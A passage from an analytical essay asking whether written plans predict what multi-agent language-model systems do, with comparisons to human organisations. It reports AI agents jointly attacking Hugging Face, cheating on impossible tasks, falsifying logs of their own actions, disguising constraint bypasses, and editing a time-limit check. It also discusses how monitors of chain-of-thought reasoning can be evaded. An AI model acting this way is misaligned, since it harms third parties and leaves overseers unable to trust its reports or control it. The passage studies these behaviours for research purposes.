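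Willison looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a version number for Bun that Bun's developers had not yet released. This gives some independent support to Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the port, but it can't confirm his account of how the agents worked.

It's less clear how much the plan would have helped a forecaster. Even without it, most programmers would have guessed that the agents would translate the code, get it to compile and run the tests. They would probably have been badly wrong about the time, but a guide to translating Zig patterns would hardly have led them to predict 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes ordinary rewrites in which an estimate of nine months turns into two years or more because the original program keeps changing.

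The plan also left open whether Bun would adopt the result. Sumner had started the project as a week-long test of a new model and didn't expect it to work. According to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, he said on May 9 that there was a "very high chance" that all the code would be thrown out. He merged it five days later. In Mintzberg's terms, the translation was a largely deliberate strategy, while Bun's move to Rust was partly emergent.

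### Why published cases are a biased sample

The two cases differ in too many ways to show why the Bun agents stayed close to their plan. Those agents had a feasible task and an engineer watching them. Many of OpenAI's agents had an impossible task and were wrong about how OpenAI would grade it, and no monitor was reading their reasoning.

Neither case is likely to be typical. The Hugging Face incident became public because it harmed another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had used their message board only to cheat on a test, outsiders might never have heard of it. Sumner's account is probably biased the other way, toward success. He works for the company that sells the model, and he would have had less reason to write about the code in such detail if he had thrown it away.

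Such selection can greatly distort estimates of how often these projects succeed. Suppose 100 teams attempt a port like this and 20 succeed. If 80% of the successful teams and 10% of the others publish accounts, 16 accounts will describe successes and 8 will describe failures. Two thirds of the published projects will have succeeded, compared with one fifth of all attempts.

In the Hugging Face records, the share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 30,000, only 4% ever used the board. Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion or use of the board, so they couldn't determine how the other agents behaved.

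The developers also control the logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without readers being told. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model. To get through the transcripts in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the reviewed agents' point of view uncritically. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including tracing the behavior back to training, could take weeks or months.

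Even complete logs may be inaccurate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. Falsified records are a problem for identifying a realized pattern from trajectories, because the method assumes that the trajectories record what the agents did.

Developers could provide better evidence by saving each system's plan at the start and publishing the outcomes of a random sample of runs, including uneventful ones. They would also need to keep the logs where the agents can't alter them.

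## Whether end-to-end training makes written plans less informative

Liu and colleagues traced much of what their bug-fixing agents did to training, and a different kind of training could make written plans better or worse guides to behavior. Developers now often train agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes whatever it wrote in high-scoring attempts, including any plan, more likely. If reward depends only on the outcome, training favors a plan only to the extent that attempts containing it score better than other attempts.

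Let $V(p)$ be the average reward of runs that begin with plan $p$, $\bar V$ the average over all runs on the task, and $\pi(p)$ the probability that the model writes $p$. In the simplest case, where the model picks from a fixed list of plans, training raises or lowers its preference for $p$ in proportion to

$$\pi(p)\,\bigl(V(p) - \bar V\bigr)$$

Nothing in this expression depends on whether the plan correctly describes what the agent does next.

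Suppose the orchestrator in the server example can write a detailed plan or a vague one, and it cuts the bill safely in 70% of runs either way. Outcome reward favors neither plan. If the developer adds a small penalty for length, training favors the vague one. But training favors the detailed plan if the sub-agents work from the plan and succeed in 80% of runs with the detailed version and 60% with the vague one.

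Training also changes the model's actions. If one workflow succeeds on nearly every training task, the model can learn to follow it whether or not a plan mentions it.

Training could lead a model to stop writing plans, to keep writing them but act on learned habits instead, or to rely on them more and so write more accurate ones. A plan that no longer influences the model's actions can still predict them well, but outcome reward does nothing to keep it accurate.

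### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers and systems. The clearest public case of a trained orchestrator was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to its announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding products use several agents, but Zhang found no disclosure of whether they train the agents to coordinate.

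Only the orchestrator learns during this training, according to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their results as observations, like the output of a command. The team chose not to train all the agents together because it is hard to tell from the final answer which of them deserves the reward. Some sub-agents may do poorly even when the answer is correct, or do well even when it is wrong.

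The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it may end up doing everything itself. An orchestrator can exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their assigned subtasks. Moonshot reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, after which the reward depends only on the final result.

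None of these terms measures whether a written plan is accurate. The finish rate comes closest because it depends on whether sub-agents can complete what the orchestrator assigned, but its weight is zero by the end of training.

Moonshot also limits the length of a run in a way that favors parallel work. For each stage $t$, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_t \Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

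If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents in parallel, and they need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the 30-step job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps reduces the count to 16, but splitting the 10-step job doesn't change it.

The training prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit, and the orchestrator learned to divide them. Someone who reads only the prompt therefore has little basis for predicting how many sub-agents will work on a task, while knowing about the training would lead them to expect many for a broad search.

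Freezing the sub-agents during training probably helps keep their assignments readable. A sub-agent that never learns can't pick up a private code, so the orchestrator has to write in language that an ordinary model understands. Moonshot also began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones, so the orchestrator couldn't rely on the quirks of one model. These safeguards don't apply to an overall plan that the orchestrator writes for itself.

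Some developers do the reverse and train a sub-agent to serve a fixed main agent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search agent that at first earned reward when its own answer was correct. This favored shallow evidence that was easy to copy. In a second stage, the agent earned reward when a fixed model answered correctly from the documents it had found, so those documents had to be useful to another model. This suggests that what agents write for one another also depends on which agent has to use it.

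This pressure would be more precise if training gave credit to individual messages. Only two of the 84 entries in Zhang's survey do this, and only one of those two estimates what would have happened with a different message. The others that assign credit mostly give it to whole agents, roles or orchestrators. A useless plan in a successful run can then share the credit, and training may need many more runs to separate the plan from what caused the success.

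### Evidence from finished models

In Liu and colleagues' study of bug-fixing agents, DeepSeek's R1 followed the plan less closely than V3 did. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model with a great deal of reinforcement learning on final answers. The result is only a hint that outcome training makes plans less informative, because the study compared four finished models. A direct test would measure how closely one model follows its plan, and how much the plan influences its behavior, before and after outcome training.

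This comparison is weak evidence that outcome training was responsible. R1's malformed tool calls ended many runs early, and DeepSeek had also trained V3 further. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, followed the plan more closely than R1. Liu and colleagues speculate that training methods and optimization for short-term reward are among the likely causes of departures from plans.

There is better evidence that training can shorten what a model writes without making it less successful. The Kimi Team used a method called Toggle, which alternates between two kinds of training. In one, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns reward only if it stays within a token budset based on the lengths of earlier correct answers. In the other, the budget doesn't apply, so the model still learns to use more tokens when they help.

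In a test on the earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance. The model repeated its checks less often and wrote out fewer routine calculations. The reduction was measured across all output, so it doesn't show whether the model's plans became shorter or less accurate. But it shows that a developer can remove a lot of text that a reader might have used, with little effect on the score.

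### Written reasoning is a separate measure

Researchers know more about chain of thought, the reasoning that models write as they work. Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this text gives people a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI systems.

Some of the reasons a model's written reasoning could become less informative also apply to its written plans. More training on outcomes could make reasoning less readable if readability doesn't improve the outcome. Rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to write such reasoning whatever it is doing. New architectures could also let models reason without writing anything down.

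In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model at the time, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a second model, called the monitor, can infer particular facts about a model's behavior, such as whether a hint planted in the task influenced the answer.

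OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a score called g-mean², which combines the monitor's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). In its basic form, it is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the cases it should.

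Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor had access to only the chain of thought, and at most output lengths when it had access to everything. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in the chain-of-thought score to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

In a few tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's even at the same length. In one set of health questions, OpenAI introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's rationale seemed independent of the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint.

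When the monitor could see only actions and final answers, Astra scored higher than Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, since in two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the influence of the hint or other change. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid them less skillfully.

Monitorability and plan adherence are different properties. Suppose an agent plans to test a patch, later writes "I'll skip the test", and skips it. Its reasoning makes the omission easy to detect, but it didn't follow its plan. Another agent might write no reasoning and still carry out every step of its plan. The results for Astra therefore don't show that its plans became less accurate. They also don't isolate the effect of outcome training, because OpenAI changed both the pre-training data and the grading used in reinforcement learning.

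OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The company suggests that the risk of evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, written reasoning should remain more informative on tasks that the model can't do without it.

### Why training may keep plans readable

In a composite AI system, sub-agents depend on what the orchestrator sends them, and an orchestrator whose context is full may have to reread its saved plan. If the plan leaves out something important, the system can fail, so outcome reward favors plans that include it.

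This pressure is stronger if a program executes the plan. In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator whose plans are executed this way. It proposes an intermediate objective, called a milestone, and writes a plan for reaching it as a graph. Each node is a subtask with an assigned agent, and each arrow means that one subtask needs another's result. The program starts each subtask once the results it needs are available. If the orchestrator doesn't write a valid plan, no sub-agent can start work.

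Unlike Moonshot's reward, the reward in E³-Orch scores the plans themselves. One part depends on whether a plan is well formed and the program can execute it. Another compares its cost with that of alternative plans written at the same point. For the part based on success, the researchers keep the history up to a plan, have the orchestrator write alternatives, and let the rest of the run continue from each. If $k$ of the $n$ runs that pass through a plan succeed, that part of its reward is

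$$R = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the plan has a higher success rate than one that failed in all $n$ attempts. With four runs, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.92 for two, and above 0.99 for four.

The trained system outperformed the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks. Its plans reliably show which agent gets which subtask and what has to happen first. They are less informative about what happens within a subtask, because no part of the reward measures whether an agent did what its node in the plan describes. The plans also don't extend far ahead, since the orchestrator plans each milestone only after seeing the results of the last one.

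Audit requirements, such as having to prove that a company vetted its customers, give developers another reason to keep plans informative. Liu and colleagues, who studied the bug-fixing agents, call for training models to follow the plans they are given instead of building task-specific plans into them.

Rewarding an agent for following a plan is riskier when the agent writes the plan itself. It could earn the full reward by writing a plan that it can hardly fail to follow, such as "inspect the system, make changes, check the results". A better reward would be the plan's normalized gain, the measure that Mayne and colleagues applied to explanations.

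Outcome training therefore seems most likely to make plans less informative when a model writes them only for itself or for a human reader. Plans that another agent or a program has to use are more likely to stay informative, at least while the recipient needs text.

### Agents that communicate without text

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that agents may need a medium other than human language. A model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, and it loses some of that information when it turns them into words. Different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiving agent can't recover the sender's exact state. They argue that these losses build up over repeated exchanges and cause agents to diverge. They suggest designing models from the start to support structured communication between agents.

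This argument is theoretical and doesn't show that the losses usually matter. The message "the test failed on line 40" leaves out almost everything about the sender's internal state, but it may contain everything the recipient needs. Agents can also correct a misunderstanding by checking the files, so errors don't have to accumulate.

If agents exchanged internal representations, outcome reward would no longer favor readable assignments. The system could still write a plan for its human operators, but its success would not depend on that plan.

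Text has practical advantages that may slow such a change. A model can't read another model's internal representations unless developers have made the two compatible. E³-Orch's orchestrator can work with agents it never encountered in training, because it chooses among them using profiles of their abilities, costs and tools.

Models can also do more of their reasoning without text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of the network several times and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read how models reason. Their concern did not depend on Astra's own reasoning being harder to monitor. It was about reasoning inside one model, not messages between agents.

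### Editing the plan in the middle of a run

Researchers could test how training affects plans by comparing three copies of the same composite AI system. One copy would get no further training, another would train only on outcomes, and a third would train on outcomes with an added reward for following plans. The researchers would then give all three the same new tasks, tools and budget, edit each copy's plan halfway through a run, and see whether its behavior changes with the plan.

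In each run, the system would write a plan and carry out about half of it. The researchers would save its files and the agents' contexts, then continue the run several times from that point. In some continuations, they would replace an upcoming step with an equally good alternative, such as moving a database to cheaper storage instead of shrinking it. In others, they would only reword that step, to check whether editing the text is itself disruptive.

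If $A$ is the original step and $B$ is the replacement, the plan's influence is

$$I = P(B \mid \text{plan names } B) - P(B \mid \text{plan names } A)$$

Suppose the copy without further training does $B$ in 70% of continuations when the plan names it and in 20% when it doesn't, so its plan has an influence of 0.50. If the figures for the copy trained on outcomes are 45% and 35%, the influence has fallen to 0.10. With 200 independent continuations per percentage, the standard error of that 0.40 fall would be about 0.065. Continuations from the same saved run aren't fully independent, so the researchers should spread them over many tasks.

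They should also measure how much the original plan improves forecasts in the unedited continuations. Together, the two measures would distinguish the possible effects of training.

| Effect of training | Written plans | Influence | Improvement in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops planning in writing | Very short or absent | Little or nothing left to edit | Close to zero |
| The plan no longer guides the work | May look the same | Falls | May fall or stay high |
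| The system relies more on the plan | Detailed enough to act on | Rises | Probably rises |

In a composite AI system, researchers should edit the orchestrator's own plan in some runs and the assignments it sends to sub-agents in others. If outcome training reduces the influence of the plan but not of the assignments, that would support the view that text keeps its influence when another agent needs it. Repeating the test with sub-agents that learn alongside the orchestrator would show whether the assignments keep their influence because the sub-agents are fixed.

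The training procedure for E³-Orch already does much of what this test requires, since it keeps the history of a run, replaces the plan and reruns the rest. Researchers would also have to insert plans of their own choosing and record which steps the agents take, whether they succeed and at what cost.

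## How far the evidence from organizations carries over to systems of language models

Researchers can save a composite AI system halfway through a run, edit its plan and let it continue. Nobody could do this with the National Film Board, so Mintzberg's group at McGill reconstructed a single history from catalogs and people's memories. Their finding, the causes they propose and their method each need a separate argument before anyone applies them to AI systems.

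Organizations often don't carry out their plans as written. There is little need to infer the same about language model agents, because experiments have shown something similar for them directly. Oota and colleagues' agents completed every step of their own plans, in order, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The rates for organizations can't be used to estimate the rates for agents, because a company's five-year plan has too little in common with an agent's six-step plan for heating a tomato.

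An explanation of why organizations depart from their plans carries over to AI systems only if AI systems depart from theirs for the same reason. A film crew may skip a planned step because it thinks the step is a waste of money, while a sub-agent may skip one because it never received the instruction. Explaining the reasons for the step might persuade the crew, but the remedy for the sub-agent is to send it the missing text.

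The method compares patterns in an organization's recorded actions with what the organization said it would do. It works for anything that leaves a record of its actions, whatever caused them to differ from its stated plans.

### Whether these systems are organizations at all

Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems, in which separate programs act in a shared environment, since the 1980s. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems built from language models lack basic features of multi-agent systems. In the older field, a social agent can negotiate with other agents, enlist their help and reason about their goals. Developers mostly train language models individually, to answer users. The models cooperate because prompts give them roles and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow passes their outputs along.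 Some of these systems do little more than take a majority vote.

If this is right, a departure from the plan in such a system resembles a software fault more than office politics. But the description fits some newer systems less well. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator to delegate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned one another work and developed unscripted conventions.

Shen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They write that the failures of their AI teams resemble those of human organizations, where information barriers and misaligned local incentives cause trouble even among well-meaning people. They also compare their reviewers' behavior to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume someone else will deal with a problem.

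The resemblance is real, but the evidence for it comes from reading transcripts. No human consultancy worked on the same ten requests, and Shen and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with human organizations to future work.

The study's own results also count against a purely organizational explanation. The ethics gap between teams and single agents hardly depended on how a team was organized, yet it nearly disappeared in two of the three kinds of task when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1. If barriers between roles were the whole cause, most of the gap should have remained with a new model in the same roles. The newer model may have written fuller assignments or raised objections more effectively, but in that case the cause lies at least partly in the model.

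### Private interests and careers

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, divide organizational failures into those where people don't want to act in the organization's interest and those where they don't know how to. Most of their survey deals with the first kind.

Garicano and Rayo give the example of an FBI agent who can either pursue leads in his own cases or help others look for broad patterns that might prevent a terrorist attack. Organizations can usually measure and reward individual work more easily, so people tend to favor it. Garicano and Rayo say that the FBI's decentralized structure, which suited solving individual cases, was crucial to the intelligence failure before the attacks of September 11, 2001. A written commitment to preventing terrorism would have been a poor predictor of how such an agent spent his time.

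A sub-agent has no salary or promotion to think about. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects this kind of conflict to vanish in a company staffed entirely by AIs. He imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so that every decision follows from a single vision. The essay is about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

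With current models, building a system from copies of one model doesn't remove the conflict. Each of Shen and colleagues' teams consisted of copies of one model, and copies in narrow roles still ignored their teammates' objections. The three Gemini agents in Emergence World's mixed population also behaved very differently from one another. Copies start with the same trained tendencies, but their roles and experiences differ.

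A company can also create the conflict by giving its agents different targets. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer where one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to conserve cash. The cash agent introduces an approval threshold for large orders, and the stock agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. The FBI agent has much the same problem, though the retailer's conflict doesn't involve careers.

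Overall, plans should be somewhat more predictive in systems of language models than in organizations, because models have no careers. An orchestrator has no department to protect and less reason to write a plan that it won't follow. When training inclines a model to act against the plan, though, its behavior may be harder to predict than a person's. Most of us can guess what a manager hoping for promotion will do, but we usually learn a model's tendencies only through testing.

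### Information lost between levels

Organizations lose information because people have limited time and sometimes prefer to hide what they know. Garicano and Rayo describe subordinates who protect their boss by withholding compromising facts. They also discuss mergers in which the two staffs misunderstand each other because they use incompatible terms.

Agents lose information too, mostly because assignments and summaries are short. According to La Malfa and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues attributed 37% of failures to misalignment between agents or poor coordination. Even small losses add up over several handoffs. If each agent passes on a given constraint 90% of the time, the constraint survives three handoffs in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of cases.

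Agents can also conceal things without having a career to protect, as the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident show.

Unintentional losses of information are much easier to fix in these systems than in a company. A program can attach the engineer's original instructions to every assignment, using some extra tokens, whereas a large company can't get every employee to read every memo. La Malfa and colleagues also recommend structured message formats from earlier research on multi-agent systems, which mark whether a message conveys information or requests an action. In the server example, "error logs take up a third of our storage" could be either, and a sub-agent that took it as a request might start deleting logs.

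Patel expects future AI copies to exchange internal representations directly and absorb what the others have learned, with almost no miscommunication. This might make the system's internal plan an excellent guide to its behavior, but outsiders would have trouble reading it. He expects the conflict of interest between a firm run by such AIs and its outside shareholders to get worse, because the AIs would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

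### Statements written for outsiders

Organizations also adopt policies because outsiders expect them to. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that a company or school gains legitimacy and resources by having the departments, goals and procedures that society considers proper. These structures often conflict with efficient work, so the organization lets daily work differ from the formal structure, which sociologists call decoupling. Because decoupling is useful to the organization, better communication wouldn't eliminate it.

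The gap between policy and practice doesn't always involve deliberate deception. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. The gap may also have changed since 1977. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes growing pressure on organizations to align policy and practice.

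The people who run a composite AI system need legitimacy even though the system doesn't, so they may copy into its prompt a policy they wrote mainly for auditors or customers. Human employees often know how seriously to take such a policy. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that even policymakers often promote practices on the unspoken understanding that nobody will take them entirely literally, and they expect "institutional accidents" where that understanding is missing.

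An agent reading a company's policy for the first time seems likely to follow it even if the company wrote it only for show. Coding agents have already rewritten working code to match outdated instruction files. Instructions written for show may therefore predict an agent's behavior better than they predict an employee's, though the company may not benefit when an agent follows them.

Reports are different because they are written to inform or satisfy a reader. The server system's phrase "storage optimization" would please a manager without revealing what happened to the logs. Training that rewards answers people like could plausibly encourage such wording, so there is no good reason to trust a system's final report more than a company's annual report.

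### Experience and memory

People who have worked somewhere for decades, as some of the Film Board's staff had, know which plans management intends to carry out and which it will soon forget. They also bring unwritten habits to the job, so a written plan covers only a small part of what guides their work.

A sub-agent usually starts with only what its orchestrator sends it. It has general habits from training but no memory of the company's previous plans, unless someone saved notes about them. The written plan should therefore influence it more than it would a human employee, but the sub-agent can't recall anything the notes leave out. An experienced administrator might remember that last year's outage investigation needed six months of logs, while a new sub-agent would have to find that in a file.

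Some memory problems return in long runs. La Malfa and colleagues cite two early systems in which models swapped roles, got stuck in endless exchanges or strayed from their assigned identities. Newer models probably do this less, but Menon and colleagues' stock-trading agents continued patterns from earlier in their context even after the prompt had changed.

The greatest difference may be how suddenly a system's members can change. A company replaces its employees over years, so last year's behavior remains a useful guide, but switching an AI system to a new model replaces every agent at once. A forecaster who relied on the record of Shen and colleagues' Opus 4.1 consultancies would have been badly wrong about the Opus 4.5 ones, even though the roles and client requests were the same.

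### Copies that make the same mistake

Members of a varied staff will misread an instruction in different ways, and some will notice the others' mistakes. Agents that run on one model may all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and warn that standardizing on one model, which looks prudent, exposes the whole organization to any flaw in that model.

Suppose an orchestrator sends one instruction to 40 sub-agents, each with a 10% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, about four will misread it on average, and the chance that all 40 get it right is $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$. If their errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 90% chance that all 40 get it right and a 10% chance that all 40 misread it. Average adherence is 90% in both cases, but the plan is usually a better guide to what the correlated system will do.

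Real copies fall between these extremes, because their contexts differ and models choose their words partly at random. In the Bun port, for example, the Claude reviewers had different contexts from the Claude agents whose code they checked. Correlated errors also help forecasters, because testing one copy reveals a good deal about the other 39, much more than testing one employee reveals about the rest of the office.

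### Speed

An organization's plan can take years to carry out, and in that time a competitor may appear or people who would lose from the change may block it. Garicano and Rayo attribute the New York Stock Exchange's inability to introduce electronic trading to this kind of resistance. When an AI system finishes its work in an afternoon, outside events have less time to disrupt it, and its sub-agents have no jobs to protect.

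But a fast system also takes many more steps before anyone checks it. If 64 agents, the most that ran at once in the Bun port, each act every 30 seconds, they take 7,680 actions an hour. If one action in a thousand departs from the plan in a way that matters, about 184 such departures will have occurred by the time an engineer checks 24 hours later. Later agents may have built on many of them, as the sub-agent did when it shortened one service's logs and then those of forty more.

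Speed also makes the order of events harder to predict if agents work without waiting for one another. Most published systems avoid this problem by running agents in sequence or in separate parallel tasks. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modeled or discussed agents acting asynchronously. By comparison, a list they cite contains more than 1,400 papers on systems of language models.

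### Sanctions and code

An employee who breaks a rule can lose a bonus or a job. Reid and colleagues consider it a crucial difference that agents, unlike employees, are not accountable for what they do. A written rule that isn't enforced may therefore have less effect on an agent than on a person. Emergence World had rules against theft and arson that the software didn't enforce, and agents in the mixed world committed both.

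Developers can make up for this by enforcing rules in code. Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, as companies already do with permissions and spending limits. Code can also enforce the order of the steps in a plan, as in Oota and colleagues' experiments, so that part of the plan predicts behavior almost perfectly. Companies enforce some rules this way too, such as with payment software that requires a second approval, but they can't enforce all of a sales department's work this way.

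A limit set in code constrains an agent only if the agent can't edit that code. Reid and colleagues report that The AI Scientist, an agent that designs and runs its own experiments, sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the researchers' time limit when its experiments exceeded it. The limit was closer to a written rule for that agent because the agent could try to change it.

### Tests that organizations rarely allow

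Garicano and Rayo say they use their cases as parables, not as direct evidence of causes. They warn that hindsight can make a chance failure look predictable, and that failed firms may differ from average ones in other ways. Economists have begun to run field experiments inside companies, but they can't return a company to an earlier state and run it again with a different plan.

Researchers can rerun an AI system many times. If it abandons its plan in 25 of 50 runs, the standard error of that 50% rate is about 7 percentage points. Researchers can't make such an estimate from the Film Board's single history. Reruns don't reproduce the same trajectory exactly, and La Malfa and colleagues note that many models vary even when the temperature, a setting for how randomly they choose words, is zero. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of runs.

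Deleting the plan is a cleaner test with language models than with people, because people remember a plan after it is taken away. If researchers delete the plan from an agent's context and files before the agent acts, the agent has no other memory of it. They also have to check earlier messages, where an orchestrator may have repeated parts of the plan.

Logs also record small actions that no company archive would keep, such as each command that failed. With them, researchers can define a pattern in advance, look for it in half the runs and check it in the other half, which was not possible in the Film Board study. Few researchers take full advantage of this. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behavior and found that only a few defined clear measures of it. Most described the episodes that stood out.

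The interviews in the McGill method carry over poorly. Mintzberg's group interviewed people who remembered why the Board had changed course. Researchers can reload an agent's saved context and ask it why it cut the logs, but the answer is new text that the model writes after the fact. Freedman and Toni's results give some reason to distrust such explanations. Rerunning the agent with one possible reason removed would be a better use of the saved context.

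These advantages are greatest in a closed test environment, because researchers can restore an agent's files but not a customer's trust or another company's servers. For deployed systems, researchers will often have only a single history to study, as they do with organizations, though a much more detailed one.

The table compares the mechanisms. The last column gives each mechanism's likely effect on how well plans predict behavior in composite AI systems, relative to organizations.

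| Mechanism | Organizations | Composite AI systems | Likely effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interests | Pay, careers, departments | No careers, but trained tendencies and conflicting targets | Better, unless training or a role pulls against the plan |
| Information lost between levels | Limited time, and motives to conceal | Short assignments and summaries, some falsified records | Similar, or better if every agent gets the full instructions |
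| Statements for outsiders | Common, and often understood as such | Reports, and policies that agents may take literally | Better for instructions, little different for reports |
| Experience | Builds up over years | Mostly training and saved notes | Better until the context fills up; a new model can make past records misleading |
| Similarity of members | Varied staff | Often copies of one model | Similar on average, but failures are more widespread |
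| Speed | Years, with resistance to change | Hours or days, with thousands of actions | Better against outside change, worse for rare departures |
| Rules | Mostly sanctions | Code, or text without sanctions | Better where code enforces the rule, otherwise possibly worse |

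## How to tell whether a group of agents pursues one goal

To tell whether a group of agents pursues one goal, an observer has to look at how the group's behavior changes when its circumstances change. The agents' prompts are not enough, because sub-agents given the same objective may work against one another, and agents given different objectives may together behave as if they shared one.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if we can predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members don't need a leader or the same objectives, so a market of buyers and sellers could qualify.

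### What counts as an agent with a goal

Jørgensen and colleagues represent a situation as a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. A decision's mechanism is a policy, and a server bill's is a price list. An intervention changes a mechanism, for example by tripling the price of log storage, and policies may then change in response.

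A rationality relation specifies which policies an agent with a given utility function $U$ could choose. The main version in the paper allows only policies with the highest expected utility. If $c$ is the context, meaning all the other mechanisms, the allowed policies are

$$R(c) = \arg\max_s \mathbb{E}_{s,c}[U]$$

A decision-maker is an agent relative to $R$ and $U$ if it adopts a policy in $R(c)$ in every possible context $c$. The same sub-agent can therefore be an agent relative to "minimize the bill" but not relative to "minimize the bill without harming service".

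This definition alone is far too broad. Suppose $U$ gives every outcome a value of 5. All policies then have the same expected utility, so all of them are optimal. Even a script that shuts down one machine every Friday is an agent relative to $U$. Since every possible behavior is consistent with $U$, knowing $U$ doesn't help predict what a system will do.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts. The Friday script does the same thing whatever the prices are, so it doesn't meet this definition. They also prove that a group whose members all have fixed policies can't be a non-trivial agent if the model of the group includes enough detail about what the members respond to.

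The extra requirement excludes only fixed behavior. A faulty script that shuts down more machines when electricity gets cheaper changes its behavior, but a constant utility still fits it. To exclude constant utilities completely, a test must also require the proposed goal to rule out some responses, and check that the system never gives them.

### An actor and a critic

To apply these definitions to a group, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Let $V$ be the variables in the detailed model and $V^*$ those in the simple one. A rule $\tau$ summarizes the detailed outcomes, and a rule $\omega$ translates each intervention $y$ into its simple counterpart. The simple model is faithful if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

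$$P\bigl(\tau(V) \mid y\bigr) = P^*\bigl(V^* \mid \omega(y)\bigr)$$

For the server system, this means that changing the prices in a model of all four agents and then summarizing what they do gives the same result as changing the prices in a model with a single decision-maker.

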